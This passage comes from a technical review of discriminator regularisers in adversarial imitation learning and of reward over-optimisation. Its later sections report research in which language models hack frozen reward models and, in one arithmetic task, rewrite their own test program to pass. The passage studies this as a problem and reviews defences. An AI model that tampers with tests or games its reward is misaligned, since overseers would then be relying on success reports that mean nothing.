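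The method needs a value for η, its estimate of the share of successes in the agent's data, but the true share rises as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept η fixed and found that 0.5 worked best for lifting. Much lower values made the discriminator reject everything, and much higher values made it accept everything. Even with the right share, the loss doesn't specify which agent states are successes. Xu and Denil leave that to the network's own tendencies, so the network could still select those states by a spurious feature.

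## What larger comparisons of regularisers show

Most papers that propose a regulariser compare it with a few others, under settings that its inventors chose. Orsini and colleagues ran a much broader test, in which they trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks and compared seven discriminator regularisers, including mixup, with no regulariser. They left out instance noise and the VDB, so the study provides no direct evidence on two of the four methods that weaken the discriminator.

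### How the study worked

Five of the tasks use simulated robots that run or walk: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The other five use a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appear twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from a human operator. Each agent learned from 11 demonstrations, thinned to every 20th state-action pair.

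In the main experiment, the researchers drew 43 settings at random for each agent, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the network sizes, the reward formula and the regulariser. They tried 25,334 combinations on each task, or about 3,200 per regulariser. This design guards against the common error of varying one setting while fixing another that interacts with it, which can favour the wrong method. Regularisers did interact with other settings, notably the discriminator's learning rate and, on Ant, input rescaling.

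The researchers evaluated each policy ten times during training and averaged the results, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. For each regulariser they report the 95th percentile of these averages, which is roughly the score someone could expect from the best of 13 random tuning attempts.

Two of the seven regularisers, dropout and weight decay, come from ordinary supervised learning. Dropout sets a random share of a network's inputs or activations to zero at each training step, and weight decay steadily shrinks the network's weights. The other five are the gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, mixup, the entropy bonus and the positive-unlabelled loss, PUGAIL.

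### The ranking

Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were slightly worse and about equal to each other. The order stayed the same when the researchers compared each regulariser at its own best settings. They were surprised that dropout and weight decay worked well, because they had not seen either used in adversarial imitation. Both worked best at high strength. The best dropout setting removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden activations, and the best weight decay was far stronger than is normal in supervised learning.

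Mixup's place is less clear. The written ranking doesn't include it among the methods just behind spectral normalisation, but *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020), revised after the larger study appeared, includes it among the methods that can match the leaders. Mixup is probably near the leading group, but the two accounts don't support a more exact position or a ranking by task.

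Dropout on the inputs is the closest thing in the study to instance noise, since it also hides part of each sample at random, but it protects against a different kind of separation. If only one coordinate reveals whether a sample came from the expert, dropping half of the inputs hides it half the time, and the discriminator's training accuracy can't exceed 75%. If ten coordinates each reveal the source, dropout hides all ten in only one of 1,024 samples on average, and the discriminator can still be almost perfect. Gaussian noise blurs all ten at once, so dropout's good result doesn't show how well instance noise would work.

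### Where regularisation mattered

Regularisers made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), but mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks. The next table pools all regularisers to show how difficulty varied by task. A 90th percentile of 0.51 means that 90% of the agents scored below 0.51.

| Task | Final score, 90th percentile | Final score, 95th percentile | Average during training, 95th percentile |
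|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| Hopper | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Pen, trained agent | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Door, trained agent | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Hammer, trained agent | 1.08 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| Door, human | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Hammer, human | 0.46 | 1.15 | 0.70 |

On the four easiest tasks, a tenth of the random combinations ended at 90% of expert level or higher, so a regulariser has little left to improve there. On Humanoid and with human demonstrations, most combinations failed, so a method that makes training less fragile can help much more.

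Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with those from a trained agent. The two sources are easy to tell apart because, for example, people pause to think and decided for themselves when a task was finished, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. On the tasks with human demonstrations, the discriminator also worked better without seeing the actions, and PUGAIL beat spectral normalisation.

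The reference score for the hammer task was 3,071 with human demonstrations, compared with 12,794 for the trained agent. The best agent that learned from people scored more than five times the human level, so it did not reproduce the demonstrations closely. Orsini and colleagues point out that the environment's reward isn't exactly what the people were trying to maximise, so a high score on the human tasks is weak evidence of faithful imitation.

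### Separating speed from final performance

The averaged score combines how fast an agent learns with how well it performs at the end. An agent that improves steadily from 0.1 to 1.0 over the ten evaluations averages 0.55. An agent that scores 0.6 at every evaluation averages 0.6 and ranks higher, although its final behaviour is much worse.

To see how training progressed, the researchers trained 30 agents per regulariser on each task, using the best value of nearly every setting. They chose the learning rate and input rescaling separately for each regulariser and task. The learning curves matched the ranking. On the four easiest tasks, agents without a regulariser performed excellently. On the others, several regularisers usually performed about equally well, and spectral normalisation was among the best except on the two human tasks.

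These tuned runs are also better evidence about the reward than the random sweep. In half of the ten tasks, better behaviour makes episodes last longer, so some agents in the random sweep could score well just because the GAIL reward is always positive. The tuned runs used the AIRL reward and a correction, from Kostrikov and colleagues, that removes much of the incentive to prolong or shorten episodes. But the study measured only how well the policies performed, so it can't show which regulariser ranked an agent's own states most accurately.

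### Is a gradient penalty indispensable?

Blondé and colleagues had reached a much stronger conclusion about one regulariser, the gradient penalty. They studied off-policy imitation, in which the agent learns from stored experience gathered by its earlier policies. Without the penalty, their agents earned almost no task reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and adding label smoothing to it helped considerably more, but the agents still performed far below the expert. With the penalty, agents came close to expert level, and label smoothing then added little.

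The penalty mattered much less in on-policy imitation, where the agent learns only from its newest experience. Agents reached their best performance without it, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they reached it sooner. But on Humanoid, the penalty still gave the best result.

#### From a steep reward to a steep value

The researchers attribute the difference to the way off-policy agents estimate long-term reward. A second network, the critic, learns the value of each action partly from its own estimate at the next step. A narrow peak in the reward can produce a peak in the critic's estimates, and training then pushes the policy towards it. On-policy GAIL adds up rewards over whole stretches of behaviour, so a single peak has less effect.

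They also try to prove that a smooth reward makes the value smooth. The idea is sound. Suppose the reward's slope is at most δ, the environment and policy are deterministic, and a small change in the state and action grows by at most a factor g per step. With a discount of γ, the value's slope is at most

δ(1 + γg + γ²g² + …) = δ/(1 − γg)

as long as γg is below 1. Their published bound is smaller, because the proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares. A simple case contradicts it. If the state never changes and γ is 0.99, the value's slope is 100δ, but their formula allows only 7.1δ. The corrected bound supports the same general conclusion, with less reassuring numbers.

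#### The reply

Orsini and colleagues answered that their tuned off-policy agents learned quickly without any explicit regulariser on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, all tasks on which the earlier paper had found a gradient penalty necessary. This refutes the claim that the penalty is always necessary. Blondé and colleagues, who had limited their claim to the computing budget and settings they used, respond that dropout, weight decay and mixup also encourage smoothness indirectly. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the agents that used none of them learned quickly.

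A better explanation is that the unregularised agents were protected in other ways. Their discriminators had a single hidden layer of 64 units, worked best at a very low learning rate, and trained on up to three million stored transitions. They also supplied the AIRL reward, which is less prone to flattening than the GAIL reward that Blondé and colleagues used. A gradient penalty may be necessary when these safeguards are missing.

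Neither study tested the VDB. Blondé and colleagues left it out partly for simplicity and partly because they regarded a bottleneck as equivalent to smoothing the labels. The theory supports that equivalence only for an ideal bottleneck on separable data. VAIL beat the gradient penalty on four of the five humanoid motions, but those experiments used on-policy learning, so they don't show how a bottleneck would perform with stored data.

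#### When a smooth reward is the wrong shape

Later work shows that smoothness can also do harm. *DecompGAIL* (2025) tested gradient penalties on two systems that imitate road traffic. In the first, where irrelevant interactions between other vehicles distorted the discriminator's scores, the penalties reduced the variance of those scores and made the traffic modestly more realistic. In the second, designed to avoid that problem, the penalties made the traffic less realistic overall, although the movement of individual vehicles improved slightly. A reward that must change gradually can't clearly separate a car that stops just short of another, which is acceptable driving, from one that travels slightly further and crashes. The penalty's weight was fixed at 1, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

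Practitioners elsewhere still favour spectral normalisation. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that it appeared to improve stability and performance, but presents this as an implementation detail, not the result of a rigorous test.

### Adversarial methods against the alternatives

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, asked whether a discriminator is worth using at all. They gave several imitation methods the same tuning budget on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. All the adversarial methods had the same kind of gradient penalty, so the experiment compares the methods rather than the regularisers. The table gives the average task reward for some of the methods.

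| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |

GMMIL, which stands for generative moment matching imitation learning, did best overall, and the researchers recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. GMMIL has no discriminator to overtrain. Its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's average similarity to the expert's data minus its average similarity to the agent's own data:

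r(x) = meanᵢ k(x, e_i) − meanⱼ k(x, a_j)

If the similarity function k is Gaussian, GMMIL's reward closely resembles the ideal AIRL reward under instance noise, which is the difference between the logarithms of the same two averages. GMMIL's success is therefore mild indirect support for rewards based on smoothed data. Like instance noise, GMMIL can't learn which differences between states matter. It also used over 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the other methods.

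The comparison put GAIL at a disadvantage by using the AIRL reward formula without the correction for episode length. GAIL's score of 13 on Hopper is consistent with an agent that has learned to fall over immediately to avoid negative rewards. The reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak. Even with the true reward, its return on Walker2D was only half that of the demonstrations.

Chirra and colleagues later found the opposite ranking with a new adversarial method. On a scale where the expert scores 1, the new method scored between 0.88 and 1.72 on four similar robots, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 0.23. The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement about cloning, since the 2021 comparison provided about 50,000 state-action pairs per task and the later one about 500.

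### The regulariser and the reward formula

The new method, DAIL, keeps the ordinary discriminator and changes only the formula that turns its output into a reward. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 formulas and selected those whose policies came closest to the expert on the simplified *Space Invaders*. The winner was

r = ½ · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1]

where x is the discriminator's logit. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. They then trained agents with DAIL and GAIL under five kinds of regularisation. The table shows average scores on the same scale from random play to expert.

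| Reward and game | None | Weight decay | Entropy bonus | Spectral normalisation | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL, *Asterix* | 0.88 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DAIL, *Breakout* | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| DAIL, *Space Invaders* | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| DAIL, average | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GAIL, *Asterix* | 1.18 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
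| GAIL, *Breakout* | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| GAIL, *Space Invaders* | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| GAIL, average | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

No regulariser was best on every game, even with the reward formula held fixed. Weight decay was the best choice for GAIL on *Asterix* and the second worst on *Breakout*. Spectral normalisation, which did best overall in the 2021 study, gave GAIL its lowest average and its lowest score on two of the three games, but did not lower DAIL's average. DAIL beat GAIL under three of the five settings, and still does if *Space Invaders*, the game used to select DAIL's formula, is excluded.

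GAIL and DAIL may respond so differently because their reward formulas have different shapes. When the logit falls from 0 to −1, the GAIL reward drops from 0.69 to 0.31, while DAIL's drops from 0.25 to 0.03. If spectral normalisation keeps all the logits close to zero, GAIL gives the agent a high reward just for staying alive, while DAIL's rewards differ more between good and bad play. DAIL's formula is weaker when the discriminator becomes very confident. At a logit of −5, the GAIL reward is 0.007 and DAIL's is 0.0000003. This may explain why DAIL did slightly worse than GAIL without a regulariser, but not why it also did worse with the entropy bonus, which discourages extreme logits.

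A regulariser that makes one reward formula work can therefore make another perform worse. If a comparison tests each regulariser with only one formula, its results may not hold for other formulas.

### A faster rate in theory

A theoretical result from September 2026 gives a different reason to regularise. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analyse an algorithm that penalises large rewards and also penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy. The reward penalty is

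(α/2) Σ_h { ω E_expert[r_h²] + (1 − ω) E_agent[r_h²] }

where h counts the steps of an episode, α sets the penalty's strength and ω divides it between expert and agent data.

With N demonstrations and K episodes of practice, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Error bounds of this kind more often shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so that halving the error takes four times as much data rather than twice as much. The faster rate is possible because the penalty is curved. A reward that differs from the best one scores worse by an amount that grows with the square of the difference, and the proof uses that amount to cancel much of the sampling error.

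This error is the gap in the regularised game, including the penalties. Zhou and colleagues state that the rate doesn't apply directly to ordinary imitation, and a rough calculation shows why. The penalty can distort the objective by an amount proportional to α, while the part of the bound that depends on the demonstrations grows like 1/(αN) when α is small. Their sum is smallest when α is proportional to 1/√N, and then shrinks only as 1/√N. The proof also assumes that the value estimates can represent every function the algorithm needs, and that the possible rewards and values are not too complex.

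The result doesn't guarantee an informative reward either. For a fixed policy, equal weights and no other restriction on the reward, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r* = (2/α)(p_E − p_π)/(p_E + p_π) = (2/α)(2D* − 1)

On every state-action pair that the expert never visits, D* is zero and the reward is −2/α, or −1 if −2/α is below the lowest reward the analysis allows. The penalty makes the reward finite, but among such pairs a fall and a near-success still get the same reward. As Zhou and colleagues note, penalising the size of the reward does not necessarily make it smooth across states.

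The bound also doesn't cover the bottleneck or instance noise. The proof relies on curvature in the reward, which a bottleneck's penalty on the information in a code doesn't supply. Instance noise changes the data the discriminator compares. Either method might have a similar guarantee, but it would need a different proof.

### Gaps in the comparisons

The table sets the main regularisers side by side, with the tests that are still missing.

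| Method | What it limits | Measured effect on the reward | Measured effect on the policy | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance noise | Detail in the inputs | Discriminator still became accurate on humanoid motion | Helped on two of five motions, slightly worse on two | Large tuned comparison; ranking of agent states |
| VDB | Information in the code | Accuracy held near 80% on a dance | Lower error than GAIL on five motions; worse on two pole-balancing tasks | Large tuned comparison; ranking of agent states |
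| Mixup | Abrupt changes between expert and agent samples | Reports of smoother rewards on robots | Little or no gain on four easy tasks | Controlled measurement of the reward |
| Capped training | The discriminator's confidence | Nearly flat reward in one table-top game | Low learning rate helped unregularised agents | Adaptive threshold against a fixed update ratio |
| Gradient penalty | Slope of the output | Less variable scores in one traffic system | Essential, unnecessary or harmful, depending on the system | Ranking of agent states across tasks |
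| Spectral normalisation | Slope of each layer | No direct measurement | Best for Orsini and colleagues; worst with the GAIL reward for Chirra and colleagues | Ranking of agent states across reward formulas |

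## Whether regularised rewards survive renewed optimisation

Almost all of these comparisons judge a reward by the policy that trained alongside it. A harder test is to freeze the reward and then optimise a policy against it, perhaps from scratch or in a new setting. The danger is reward over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while performance on the true objective stalls or falls. Researchers also call this reward hacking, especially when the policy exploits a specific flaw in the reward.

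### Frozen and co-trained rewards

Once frozen, a discriminator can no longer correct scores that the policy has learned to exploit. Freezing is a problem even if the discriminator is perfect, because its output only compares the expert with the policy it last trained against.

Suppose the expert spends half its time on each of two exercises, while the agent spends 60% on the first and 40% on the second. The optimal AIRL reward is −0.18 for the first exercise and 0.22 for the second, so the agent correctly learns to do more of the second. If the discriminator keeps training, both rewards reach zero when the split is even, and they change sign if the agent overshoots. But if the reward is frozen, the policy that maximises it does only the second exercise.

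A smooth reward is easier to learn from, but its maximum may still be in the wrong place. In the two-point example of instance noise, with the agent at 0, the expert at 1 and σ = 1, the AIRL reward at position x is x − 0.5. The table compares this reward with a true score of −|x − 1|, the negative distance from the expert, and with the reward after the agent moves to 2 and the discriminator is retrained.

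| Position | True score | Frozen reward | Retrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (expert) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −4 | 4.5 | −3.5 |

The frozen reward is a straight line, as smooth as a reward can be. It guides a policy that starts at 0 to the expert's position at 1, but it keeps increasing beyond that point, so the policy keeps moving away without limit. More noise would make the line less steep but would not create a peak at 1. Retraining reverses the slope, which moves the policy back. NEAR's energy function uses only the expert's half of the formula and peaks at the expert's position, so freezing it is less risky in this example.

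### Rewards learned in one maze and used in another

Peng and colleagues tested a reward by learning it in a maze, freezing it, and using it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. The expert travels from the bottom of the maze to a fixed target at the top. The reward should still work in the mirrored maze if it describes the target, but not if it describes the expert's route.

Their method, VAIRL, adds the variational bottleneck to AIRL, whose discriminator has a special form:

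D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The formula includes the policy's own action probability π(a|s), so f doesn't have to change when the policy does. The function h absorbs reward terms that don't affect which policy is best, and g is the part meant to transfer. Fu and colleagues showed that, under certain restrictions on the environment, the optimal g equals the expert's true reward plus a constant. VAIRL passes the states through noisy encoders before they reach g and h.

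The C-maze has one internal wall, and the larger S-maze has two. Peng and colleagues set the information limit at 0.5 for the C-maze and 0.05 for the S-maze, and updated the discriminator 100 times between policy updates. The table shows the new policies' mean true return in the mirrored mazes over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Source of the frozen reward | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
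| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL, KL limit off | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL, gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| VAIL | −65.6 ± 18.9 | 20.8 ± 39.7 |
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| Expert, for comparison | −5.1 | 153.2 |

On the C-maze, adding the bottleneck to the gradient penalty did not improve results, and the gradient penalty alone did slightly better than VAIRL. VAIRL's lead over plain AIRL was smaller than the spread of AIRL's runs. The KL limit did matter there, since switching it off lowered VAIRL's return from −10.0 to −25.5, below that of plain AIRL.

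Most of VAIRL's gain on the S-maze appeared with the bottleneck's KL limit off. Adding the encoders and their noise raised the return from −0.2 to 62.3, and adding the limit raised it to 74.0. With five runs and spreads of 33 and 39, the second increase is only about half its standard error. Peng and colleagues argue that the noise alone can't explain VAIRL's improvement, because returns fell on both mazes without the limit. The C-maze results support this argument much better than the S-maze results do.

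The best evidence for VAIRL comes from combining it with a gradient penalty. The combination matched the expert on the S-maze, while the penalty alone achieved nothing. However, the comparison did not test the encoders with the penalty but without the information limit. The encoders reached 62 with neither the limit nor the penalty, so adding the penalty alone might have raised them to the expert's level.

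VAIL's frozen reward did much worse than GAIL's on the C-maze. On the S-maze, its average was higher than GAIL's, but its standard deviation was almost twice that average. Adding a bottleneck to an ordinary discriminator therefore doesn't reliably make its reward reusable. This is unsurprising if the reward still reflects only the difference between the expert and the last policy.

The test measures final returns, not how the learned and true rewards changed during retraining. A poor result could mean that the frozen reward had its maximum in the wrong place, or that it was too flat or erratic to learn from. Peng and colleagues' maps of the rewards give some evidence about their shape. VAIRL's rewards were smoother than the baselines' and closer to the true reward, and with a gradient penalty the S-maze reward rose gradually towards the target.

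The two mazes are also hard to compare. For the S-maze, the researchers retrained the policies with batches five times as large, twice as many iterations and a smaller step size. They describe the true reward as minus the distance to the target, less a small penalty for large actions. This can never be positive, yet the expert scored 153 on the S-maze, so the scoring there must have differed from the description.

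### The same bottleneck in reward models for language models

Over-optimisation is a well-known problem in language models trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. The reward model normally stays fixed during this stage, so this setting is a good test of whether a bottleneck makes a fixed reward harder to exploit.

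Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, gave the reward model the same kind of noisy code as the VDB. For a preferred response x_w and a rejected response x_l, training maximises

log sigmoid(r(x_w) − r(x_l)) − β { KL[p(z|x_w)‖N(0, I)] + KL[p(z|x_l)‖N(0, I)] }

where r is the score computed from the noisy code z and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards correct predictions of the human choice. The second limits what the code holds about each response, with a fixed β instead of VAIL's adjustable one.

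Miao and colleagues want the code to drop only information that is irrelevant to human preference, but the second term penalises all information about the response. If people tend to prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choice, so the objective doesn't automatically remove information about length. Still, language models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, which suggests that the bottleneck weakened the preference for length.

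#### Learned score against true score

To measure over-optimisation, Miao and colleagues needed a true score they could obtain as often as necessary, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of up to 1.4 billion parameters, on its rankings, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

With a standard reward model, the learned score kept rising late in training while the true score fell. Training was much less stable when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the preference pairs. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the wrong labels. InfoRM was also more robust when the language model trained on a different set of prompts from the reward model.

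The usual remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the language model's word probabilities close to their values before reinforcement learning. Increasing this penalty up to 0.001 helped the standard reward model, but increasing it further reduced the final true score. InfoRM did better than the standard model with any of the penalties tested.

This is the most direct evidence that a bottleneck can protect a frozen reward. It covers only the optimisation the researchers ran, so the "true" score might still fall with further optimisation. That score also comes from another learned model, which may share some of the smaller models' errors.

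#### Results without a true score

The researchers also trained reward models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare responses from the language models trained with them. On prompts that ask for help, the model trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against the model trained with a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. On summarisation, it won 70.4% and lost 11.6%.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to four language models and added a penalty on unusual codes. The table shows how often its methods won and lost against a standard reward model with a KL penalty; the remaining comparisons were ties.

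| Language model | InfoRM, helpfulness prompts | InfoRM, harmlessness prompts | InfoRM with code penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% won, 9.9% lost | 34.9% won, 28.4% lost | 42.8% won, 16.1% lost |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% won, 9.1% lost | 37.6% won, 32.9% lost | 45.2% won, 20.2% lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% won, 14.7% lost | 29.7% won, 37.8% lost | 33.9% won, 27.1% lost |
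| Llama3-8B | 63.1% won, 12.1% lost | 25.1% won, 27.3% lost | 42.1% won, 18.8% lost |

InfoRM's bottleneck reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. InfoRM won easily on helpfulness, but on harmlessness (how the model handles dangerous requests) it lost more often than it won for two of the four language models. Its harmlessness win rate also declined late in training, which the researchers interpret as remaining reward hacking.

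These differences in behaviour are much larger than those in the reward models' accuracy. On new pairs from the training datasets, InfoRM and the standard reward model usually predicted human choices about equally well. On four other benchmarks, InfoRM was 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points more accurate. Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates.

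### Detecting exploitation from the code

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward by looking for heavy repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. InfoRM gave most of these responses codes far from those of responses the language model wrote before reinforcement learning.

The 2024 version of their warning signal groups the new responses into clusters. It measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest earlier response, multiplies that distance by the cluster's size and adds up the results. In one run with a standard reward model, this total jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared.

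The later version measures each response separately. If the earlier responses have codes with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new code z is

d(z) = √[(z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the earlier codes varied little. If those codes follow a Gaussian distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the method can flag responses that would occur less than 1% of the time. For a code of 128 numbers, the cutoff is a distance of about 13, compared with a typical distance of 11.3. The warning signal is the share of responses that exceed the cutoff.

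The code penalty in the table uses the same distance. The language model receives r − γd(z) instead of r, so a response with an unusual code needs a higher r to earn the same reward. The paper justifies this with a worst-case argument. If the reward is a linear function of the code with uncertain weights, the lowest plausible reward for a response is the estimated reward minus a multiple of a distance like d.

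The problem returned when the bottleneck was too weak. On Llama2-7B, the share of outliers rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low when it was 0.1 or higher. The share of outliers can therefore help to choose β when no true score is available.

The evidence for the signal has two weaknesses. GPT-4 judged both the quality of the responses and which of them were exploits, so its errors could affect both sides of the comparison. A low share of outliers is weak evidence that the code penalty works, because the penalty directly discourages outliers. A policy could avoid the penalty by finding overrated responses whose codes look normal.

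### What carries over to discriminators

InfoRM and the VDB use the same encoder and KL term, so InfoRM's results make it more plausible that a bottleneck can improve a frozen discriminator reward. The main reason for caution is that their labels differ. InfoRM learns from human preferences, which partly reflect quality, so a code that predicts them must keep some information about quality. A discriminator's labels record only where the data came from, so a compressed code may keep a spurious feature instead.

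InfoRM's bottleneck is meant to keep everything needed to predict the preference, whereas the VDB's is meant to keep too little to identify a sample's source. InfoRM's experiments don't test whether a bottleneck prevents a reward from becoming flat, because the reward model doesn't compete with the policy during training.

The outlier signal would need changes before it could monitor an imitation agent. A language model already writes reasonable responses before reinforcement learning, so a large departure from them is a sensible warning. An imitation agent usually starts incompetent and has to depart from its early behaviour. Its codes could instead be compared with the expert's, but every early state might then be an outlier. A VDB may also give all unsuccessful states nearly the same code, so a new kind of failure would not show up as an outlier. Miao and colleagues found that outliers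 were not a reliable sign of exploitation in reward models without a bottleneck, so the signal can't simply be added to an ordinary discriminator.

### A discriminator alongside an automatic check

Language models also provide a recent test of a discriminator that keeps training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined one with an automatic check of the model's answers. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two:

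reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

D is the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations, so the product of correctness and D is always between 0 and 1. With the AIRL reward in place of D, a correct answer with a D of 0.1 would earn −2.2, less than the zero for a wrong answer. The GAIL reward avoids this but has no upper limit, so a few answers wrongly given a high D could dominate an update.

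#### A test that the model can rewrite

The researchers measured reward hacking with arithmetic puzzles in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, its solution and the program that tests the solution. The model is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but it can earn the reward by rewriting the test to accept any solution.

The learned policy's apparent score is the share of its solutions that pass the returned test, and its true score is the share that pass the original test. Damani and colleagues define the rate of reward hacking as the difference between the two scores. Another AI model wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them also included tampering with the test.

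After supervised training on the demonstrations, training on the check alone produced a hacking rate above 96%, even with a KL penalty. VARL's rate was 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. With the discriminator's reward alone, hacking was rare, but the model hardly improved at the puzzles. In VARL, the discriminator limited hacking while the policy learned from the check to find correct answers.

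VARL began to exploit the test at around step 30, but the hacking rate soon fell to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that tampering became common enough for the discriminator to associate it with the model's answers. The density ratio supports this explanation. If all of the model's passing answers tampered with the test and 10% of the demonstrations did, an optimal discriminator based only on tampering would give the model's passing answers a D of 0.09.

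The same calculation doesn't explain why hacking remained so rare. If tampering fell to 1% of the model's passing answers, it would be more common among the demonstrations than among those answers, and the optimal D for a tampered answer would rise to 0.91. An ideal discriminator would therefore push the rate back towards 10%. Hacking may have stayed rare because of the discriminator's limited training or other features of the answers. None of the baselines used a frozen discriminator, so the experiment doesn't measure how much continued training helped.

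When the researchers added the rewards instead of multiplying them, a tampered answer still earned the full point for passing the check, and VARL did worse on the puzzles. On a program-repair task, where the check was harder to exploit, adding or multiplying made little difference.

#### The instability that remained

Damani and colleagues state that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. They trained the discriminator for 20 steps before the policy started learning. After that, half of the model's answers used to train the discriminator came from recent batches and half from the whole history of training, so that it would still detect earlier exploits. Like GAPT, VARL also pauses the discriminator when it gets too far ahead of the policy, which VARL defines as reaching 80% accuracy on the latest answers. They used that threshold in every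 experiment, so its contribution is unknown.

Training could still go wrong in story writing. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the model's stories then swung widely during training, and their quality scores were lower than when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone. The swings resemble the two-point example, in which each retrained reward moves the agent back towards the expert but doesn't specify where it should stop.
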